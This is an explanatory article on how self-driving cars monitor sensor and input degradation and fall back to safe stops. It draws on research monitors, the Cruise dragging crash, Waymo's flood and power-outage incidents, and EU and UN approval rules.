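The adjusted YOLO detector found more pedestrians in 377 images and lost precision in only 25. That is a good tradeoff, but the detector still missed more than half of the pedestrians in an average image, and lowering the threshold can't help it detect someone completely hidden by fog. The fixed threshold of 0.7 was fairly strict, and the detector would also have found more pedestrians with a lower fixed threshold for every image, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the monitor.

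In a separate test on only five images, the flow's score fell for all six kinds of added damage, including darkness, blur, dirt and lens flare, though at very different rates. The flow also gave clear images from the CARLA simulator much lower scores than real ones, so the monitor would raise alarms there even in clear weather. To measure its delay in CARLA, a tester would first have to retrain the flow on simulated images, and would then be testing a different monitor from the one in the car.

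*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) is a harder test of whether a monitor can measure severity. Aher took ten clips of real driving in Michigan, each about four seconds long, and applied 12 kinds of artificial damage at five strengths, which gave 600 damaged clips. A network then estimated the camera's health in each clip on a scale from 0 to 1. Aher calculated the correct answers from the strength of the damage, so they fall steadily as severity increases. The network's estimates fell steadily for only six of the 12 kinds. The estimates below are averages, and undamaged clips averaged 0.380.

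| Damage | Mildest | Middle | Strongest | Falls steadily over all five strengths? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underexposure | 0.353 | 0.208 | 0.059 | Yes |
| Rain | 0.322 | 0.226 | 0.132 | Yes |
| Fog | 0.057 | 0.041 | 0.028 | Yes |
| Low light | 0.426 | 0.460 | 0.171 | No |
| Sensor noise | 0.388 | 0.522 | 0.457 | No |

Clips with the strongest sensor noise scored as healthier than undamaged ones, so no threshold could separate them correctly. Estimates for fog fell steadily as it thickened, but they were already close to zero at the mildest strength, which people can barely see. A monitor like this would raise the alarm in a light haze and then have little range left to distinguish haze from thick fog. Two undamaged night clips scored 0.149 and 0.181, close to the 0.132 average for the strongest rain, so a threshold that reliably caught heavy rain would probably also give false alarms on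 ordinary city streets at night.

These results come from a baseline network in a single-author preprint, and a better network might do well on the same clips. Aher's measure of health also depends on how much damage he applied, not on whether that damage makes a driving network perform worse. If compression artefacts don't affect the driving, a monitor that ignores them is working correctly. Each damaged clip has one kind of damage at one strength, whereas rain on a real road often comes with poor light and drops on the lens.

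Neither experiment measured detection time. Kees and colleagues scored single images, and Aher's clips are damaged from the first frame to the last. A timing test would need clips in which fog or glare begins at a known moment, so the tester could record how long the monitor took to respond.

### Clear pictures of unfamiliar things

Poor image quality is only one reason a network can fail. An overturned lorry photographed in good daylight can have the same brightness, contrast and sharpness as an upright one. If so, the flow must give both images the same score, however much the overturned lorry differs from what the detector was trained on. The monitor would then keep the strict threshold of 0.7, and the detector might discard a low-confidence detection of something in the road.

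The same problem can occur within a familiar scene. Kees and colleagues point out that the properties they use describe the whole image, while local properties may matter more for finding a pedestrian. A person in deep shadow, for example, barely changes the average brightness of a sunny street. The researchers plan to apply the method to individual parts of the image.

Monitoring the content of images instead can miss damage to the images themselves. Large pretrained networks turn images into features that represent their content, and a flow can learn which features are common. When Kees and colleagues replaced their simple properties with features from one such network, ResNet-18, the monitor could not reliably detect any of the six kinds of damage. They explain that these features are meant to capture content and ignore small changes in the picture. Training a flow directly on the pixels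 doesn't solve the problem either, because earlier research they cite found that such flows mainly learn local detail. A car probably needs at least two monitors, one for quality and one for content, and each adds false alarms.

A content monitor also has to separate dangerous novelty from harmless novelty. A bus with a new advertisement on its side is an out-of-distribution input in some sense, but it doesn't require braking. Testers can produce fog at a series of densities and measure how quickly a monitor reacts to each. They have no comparable scale for unfamiliar objects, so a monitor that recognises an overturned lorry in time may still miss an object they didn't think to test.

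### What a statistical guarantee covers

Some monitors come with a mathematical guarantee that seems to avoid this difficulty. *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) presents a method with a guaranteed limit on false alarms that assumes nothing about what the unfamiliar data will look like. The method treats each run of a robot, such as one drive, as an episode. After every new episode, a small network compares data from that episode with data from a randomly chosen old one and predicts which is newer. If conditions haven't changed, the network can't do better than chance.

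The monitor keeps a running score that starts at 1. A correct guess multiplies the score by about 1.46 and a wrong guess by about 0.54, so the score stays at 1 on average if conditions don't change. If the monitor raises the alarm when the score reaches 100, the chance of it ever giving a false alarm is at most 1%, by a theorem about such sequences.

The method has no matching guarantee for how soon it detects a real change. Luo and colleagues explain that no such guarantee is possible in general, because a change may be too small to detect quickly. In their experiments with a simulated taxiing aircraft and a free-floating space robot, the alarm always came before a failure, and up to 11 times sooner than with an earlier method. But even if every guess is correct, the score takes at least 13 episodes to pass 100. For a car, that would mean 13 drives, while sudden glare leaves only a few seconds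 to respond. Luo and colleagues say they did not design the method to trigger a safety response within an episode.

An input monitor can still help with slow changes, such as a camera that degrades over weeks. Luo and colleagues compare this with a bolt that loosens for a long time without any effect and then falls out. If driving performance also holds steady and then drops suddenly, measuring it gives no warning, but an input monitor can give one, provided that the conditions themselves change gradually.

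Another kind of guarantee applies to a single manoeuvre. Reuter and colleagues predict how far a car with weakened steering or drive will stray sideways from its planned path, so that the car can reject a manoeuvre before attempting it. They simulated 33,300 manoeuvres on road shapes measured in Brunswick and trained a network to predict a range for the largest deviation. Using a method called conformal prediction, they measured how far the true deviations fell outside the predicted ranges on 4,000 manoeuvres kept out of the training, then adjusted the ranges to contain the true value at least 90% of the time.

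On a further 4,000 manoeuvres, the ranges contained the true deviation in 90.8% of cases, but the rate was 94.3% on stretches with little curvature and only 84.8% on the others. The team then made the adjustment separately for each group, a technique called equalized coverage, and the rates became 90.5% and 90.8%.

In one example, a simulated car with badly weakened steering needed to change lanes around a parked vehicle, with about 0.75 m of room on each side. The predicted upper limit was 0.87 m for the sharpest lane change, which the car would reject, and 0.56 m for a gentler one, which was acceptable. If every option had been too risky, the car would have stopped in its lane. This is a graceful response to a decline, and the car decides on it before the manoeuvre begins.

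The guarantee holds only if new manoeuvres come from the same kinds of roads, speeds and faults as those used for the adjustment, and if the car's remaining steering and drive capacity is already known. The 90% is an average over each group, so some cases within a group, such as very tight bends, may do worse. Reuter and colleagues state that the method can't support claims about out-of-distribution settings or the perception of moving objects, and that it still needs testing on a real vehicle.

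Engineers could also apply conformal prediction to a camera's detection range, but relying on average coverage would be more dangerous there. Suppose fog makes up 1% of driving. Predicted ranges that are right 91% of the time in clear conditions and never right in fog would still meet a 90% guarantee overall. Equalized coverage would fix this if the engineers treated fog as a separate group and had enough foggy examples. The car would then have to recognise fog before it could use the right range.

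## Whether the reduced mode is itself safe

A timely alarm helps only if the car then does something safer than carrying on. It may slow down, pull over or stop where it is, and each is a driving task. To pull over, the car has to find a free stretch of kerb, check for cyclists on the inside and judge the traffic in any lane it crosses, often with the same sensors that set off the alarm. The reduced mode therefore has triggering conditions of its own. For example, snow may make the car pull over by hiding the lane markings, and may also hide the kerb.

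Stopping in the lane requires the least perception from the car, but everyone behind has to avoid it. In a car park, a driver travelling at 3 m/s who takes 1.5 s to react and brakes at 6 m/s² stops within 5.3 m. On a motorway at 30 m/s, the same driver needs 120 m. If the car stopped because fog had cut visibility to 100 m, that driver hits it at 15.5 m/s (56 km/h).

EU lawmakers make a similar distinction in draft recitals to a 2026 amendment, published by the Norwegian legal site Europalov. They call for additional technical requirements for automated valet parking, which takes place at very low speed in parking areas.

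### A pull-over with a pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses their reports to reconstruct what the car did.

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
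|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The other car hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 s | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead; braking now would have avoided her |
| 0 s | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | It comes to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
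| 5.8 s | The wheel slip triggers a second degraded mode, which slows the car |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The car had braked because it detected something in the road ahead, but by then it was no longer reliably classifying the object as a pedestrian. It then chose to pull over because it mistook the impact for a side impact. A mapping error also contributed to its decision to move. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so the system had this weakness even when intact. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them.

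The second degraded mode responded to wheel slip and didn't recognise a person either. Without it, the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. This somewhat supports using simple monitors that rely on a physical signal, although this one took effect only after the harm had begun.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it had already begun to pull over. Koopman argues that a car should wait briefly for remote help after a collision, and should not move until it has located every vulnerable road user, including anyone underneath it. He suggests that Cruise may have favoured a quick pull-over because its stranded cars had previously blocked traffic and drawn heavy criticism.

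California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said it did so partly because Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles on 2 November and shut down its public robotaxi service for an extended period.

### Slowing down for water

A car can enter a reduced mode and still drive into the hazard. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. The flood swept it into Salado Creek, though nobody was hurt, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). The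 car had detected the hazard and entered a reduced mode, but the third claim, a safe end to the trip, failed.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. It said they tended to slow but not stop for floodwater on higher-speed roads, and did not give a cause. On the day of the incident, it had already restricted where and when its cars could drive, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at risk of flooding. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report in May, and NHTSA required an amended report describing the remedy.

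Even with the restrictions in place, videos from later in May showed two Waymo cars stopping in floodwater in Atlanta, and the company paused its service in six cities across Texas, Georgia and Tennessee. The Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* (2026), which relays a New York Times report, adds that Waymo had believed it could fix the software without interrupting service. The article does not explain why the two cars stopped or whether they were on the faster roads that the restrictions covered.

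The requirement "stop for floodwater" is incomplete. The car has to stop before it reaches the water, in a place where the water won't reach it and other drivers won't run into it. A tester could check this by varying the water's depth, the distance at which it becomes visible and the speed of the traffic behind.

### Two Teslas in live motorway lanes

There is much less public evidence about two deaths on American motorways in October 2025. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) relays an investigation in which the news site Electrek matched the crashes to redacted reports that Tesla had sent to the federal regulator.

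At about 9.25 pm on 6 October, a 2020 Model 3 stopped in the centre eastbound lane of the I-4 in Florida. A lorry clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. Just after 3 am on 31 October, another 2020 Model 3 stopped on the Loop 202 in Mesa, Arizona, and a pickup hit it from behind, killing its driver. Tesla confirmed in its reports that a driver-assistance system was engaged in both cars and that both were at 0 mph.

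Tesla redacted the description of each crash, the software version and the field for the system's operating area, calling them confidential business information. As a result, the public cannot tell what either car had detected, whether the stop was a fallback, or whether Tesla changed anything afterwards. The public also has no explanation of why the drivers, who were responsible for supervising the cars, did not move them. The crashes are evidence that being stopped in a live lane at night is dangerous, but nobody outside Tesla and the regulator can tell whether they also indicate a faulty reduced mode.

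European records are no more open. The Dutch regulator approved Tesla's FSD Supervised under UN Regulation 171 in April 2026 and kept its safety review secret at Tesla's request.

### When one condition stops many cars

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. There were so many requests that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

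Waymo then paused its service in the area, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It later began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. It also promised to improve its emergency procedures and training for first responders.

A test of one car would probably not have revealed the problem. If the car waited 30 seconds at a dark signal, received its answer and drove on safely, most testers would pass it. For a fleet, the result also depends on how many requests arrive at once. Ten operators who each need 30 seconds per request, for example, can together answer 20 a minute.

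| Requests per minute | Cars waiting after 30 minutes | Wait for the next car |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | few | short |
| 22 | 60 | 3 minutes |
| 30 | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 40 | 600 | 30 minutes |

In practice, the queue would stop growing once most of the fleet was in it, because waiting cars send no new requests. Even so, the service works well up to about 20 requests a minute and deteriorates quickly above that. The fleet can therefore have a sharp threshold even if every car responds to each dark signal with the same caution.

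According to a post from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis, so clearing the street could mean moving particular cars first. This may be difficult for a company whose software and remote staff handle each car independently.

Per-car averages don't show whether cars stop at the same time, just as averages don't reveal common-cause failures in two-channel designs. In a fleet of 500 cars, each might spend a thousandth of its time stopped in traffic. If the stops are independent, an average of 0.5 cars are stopped at any moment, and the chance that ten or more are stopped together is less than one in a billion. If the stops all come from citywide events totalling about nine hours a year, each car still spends a thousandth of its time stopped, but all 500 stop at once.

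In the flood pauses, the cars also responded to one condition in the same way, but the company made the decision centrally and could choose where they would wait. Such a planned withdrawal is much safer than hundreds of separate stops if the company orders it early enough. In San Francisco, Waymo ordered the withdrawal after the cars had already added to the congestion.

The Cruise crash and the power cut also suggest opposite design changes. The Cruise car moved without waiting for human guidance and dragged someone, whereas Waymo's cars waited for guidance and blocked streets. A sensible rule would make the car wait after a collision, when moving could injure someone, but let it cross a junction that has lost power without asking, if its view is clear. This rule only works if the car correctly identifies why it stopped, which the Cruise car failed to do.

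Engineers could test a fleet by simulating all its cars at once, with a realistic number of remote staff. They would switch off more and more traffic signals and record how many cars were blocking a lane after ten minutes and after an hour. This would give a degradation curve for the whole service.

### What the rules require

The EU has the most detailed requirements of the three sets of rules here. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, such as driverless shuttles and cars that park themselves. In its terms, a minimal risk manoeuvre brings the car to a minimal risk condition, which must be stable and stopped. The original text sets these requirements:

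| Situation | Required response |
|---|---|
| The car reaches the edge of its operational design domain | Perform a minimal risk manoeuvre and warn any operator |
| A fault does not significantly affect performance | Respond safely |
| A failure prevents the system from driving | Perform a minimal risk manoeuvre |
| A failure affects the brakes or steering | Adapt the manoeuvre to the performance that remains |
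| The car has been in an accident | Aim to stop, then aim to reach a minimal risk condition |
| The car is to leave the minimal risk condition | First confirm, by self-checks or through an operator, that the cause has gone |

During the manoeuvre, the car must stop "in the safest possible place", given the traffic and the road. It should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe. Stopping from 30 m/s at that rate takes 7.5 s and 113 m. This gives following drivers more warning than an emergency stop, but the car has to drive safely for longer in its reduced state.

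"Safest possible" is a relative standard. If a motorway has no hard shoulder and the car can't change lanes, the safest place available may be a live lane. The accident rule also doesn't require the car to check for people underneath before it moves. The Cruise car stopped after the collision and then tried to reach a minimal risk condition, which is roughly the sequence the regulation describes, although the general requirement to avoid unreasonable risk would still weigh against what it did.

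As evidence, the manufacturer submits its safety concept, selected scenarios, test results and their uncertainty, and a declaration that the system poses no unreasonable risk. It also sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data and the performance of competent, careful human drivers. The car must recognise rain, snow, fog and light levels as limits of its operational design domain, but the performance requirements do not include a measured degradation curve for any of them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026 and, according to the draft recitals, several definitions needed to change.

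The newer United Nations regulation is not yet in force. WP.29, the UN body responsible for vehicle rules, adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries that signed the underlying agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, with the provisional number 185.

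UN News (2026) lists the evidence manufacturers will need: an audited safety management system, credible test environments (including simulators), a demonstration that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and continuous monitoring on the road. According to a session report on the regulatory tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, one of the drafting group's chairs said in March that the text relies more on these than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A companion global technical regulation also favours a safety case over a single performance threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer could include degradation curves in its safety case, but none of these accounts mentions a duty to measure them.

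The UN drafts use the term "mitigated risk condition", a weaker term than "minimal". In April 2026, SAE International proposed changing the section on reporting cars that fail to reach this condition. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE argued that the draft did not require a report when a car reached the condition but stopped in an unsafe place, and did not define an unsafe place. On that reading, a car that stopped in a live lane would count as having completed its fallback successfully. WP.29 changed the fallback requirements again before adopting the regulation in June, according to a later GlobalAutoRegs summary, so the final wording may differ.

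In the Cruise and flood cases, US companies and regulators acted after something had gone wrong. The companies filed recalls with NHTSA, and California suspended Cruise's permits. Waymo's flood recall cites a safety defect but no breach of a federal safety standard. In such a recall, the company must describe the defect and the remedy, but it does not have to show how the car's performance changes as water gets deeper.

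### Whether cautious stops prevent more harm than they cause

Developers can reply that an unnecessary stop is usually a nuisance, while failing to stop can kill someone. Waymo said it introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. It also pointed to its safety record over more than 100 million miles.

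Waymo's low injury-crash rates, which the company calculates itself, are the best evidence for the reply. They come from a fleet that makes cautious stops, so any crashes these stops cause have not cancelled out the fleet's advantage. But the rates do not isolate the effect of stopping, and a fleet that stopped less often, or in better places, might be safer still.

Crash rates also leave out some of the harm a stopped car can do, such as a patient's death caused by delaying an ambulance. The Dallas Observer describes a video of a Waymo car blocking an ambulance near a mass shooting in Austin on 1 March 2026. It does not report why the car was there or whether the delay harmed anyone, so the case doesn't show that a cautious stop caused harm.

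The trade-off depends on three numbers. Let g be the share of alarms that are genuine, c the probability of a crash if the car drives on after a genuine alarm, and s the probability that the stop itself causes a crash. If both kinds of crash are equally severe and stopping always prevents the first kind, a stop reduces harm when

g × c > s.

If a car stops for ten minutes in a motorway lane carrying 1,200 vehicles an hour, 200 drivers will approach it. If each has a one in 20,000 chance of hitting it, s is about 1%. At the threshold where 18% of the earlier fog monitor's alerts were genuine, stopping is worthwhile only if driving on in real fog would cause a crash more than 5.6% of the time. On a quiet street where s is one in 10,000, that figure falls to about 0.06%. The same alert can therefore justify stopping on the street but not on the motorway, where slowing down and leaving at the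 next exit may be safer.

No developer appears to have published c or s for its fleet. A developer could estimate s by counting crashes and near misses around its stopped cars, including those that involve only other vehicles. It could estimate c by replaying the moments before each stop in a simulator and letting the car drive on. That estimate would be only as reliable as the simulator, and fog and floodwater are hard to simulate well.

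The EU regulation already requires some of the necessary records. An approved vehicle must log every minimal risk manoeuvre and every minimal risk condition it reaches, with the position, the time to within a second and, where appropriate, the reason. If regulators pooled these logs across a fleet, they could see where cars stop, how often many stop together and what causes the stops. They would still need crash and traffic data from the same places to work out whether the stops did more good than harm.
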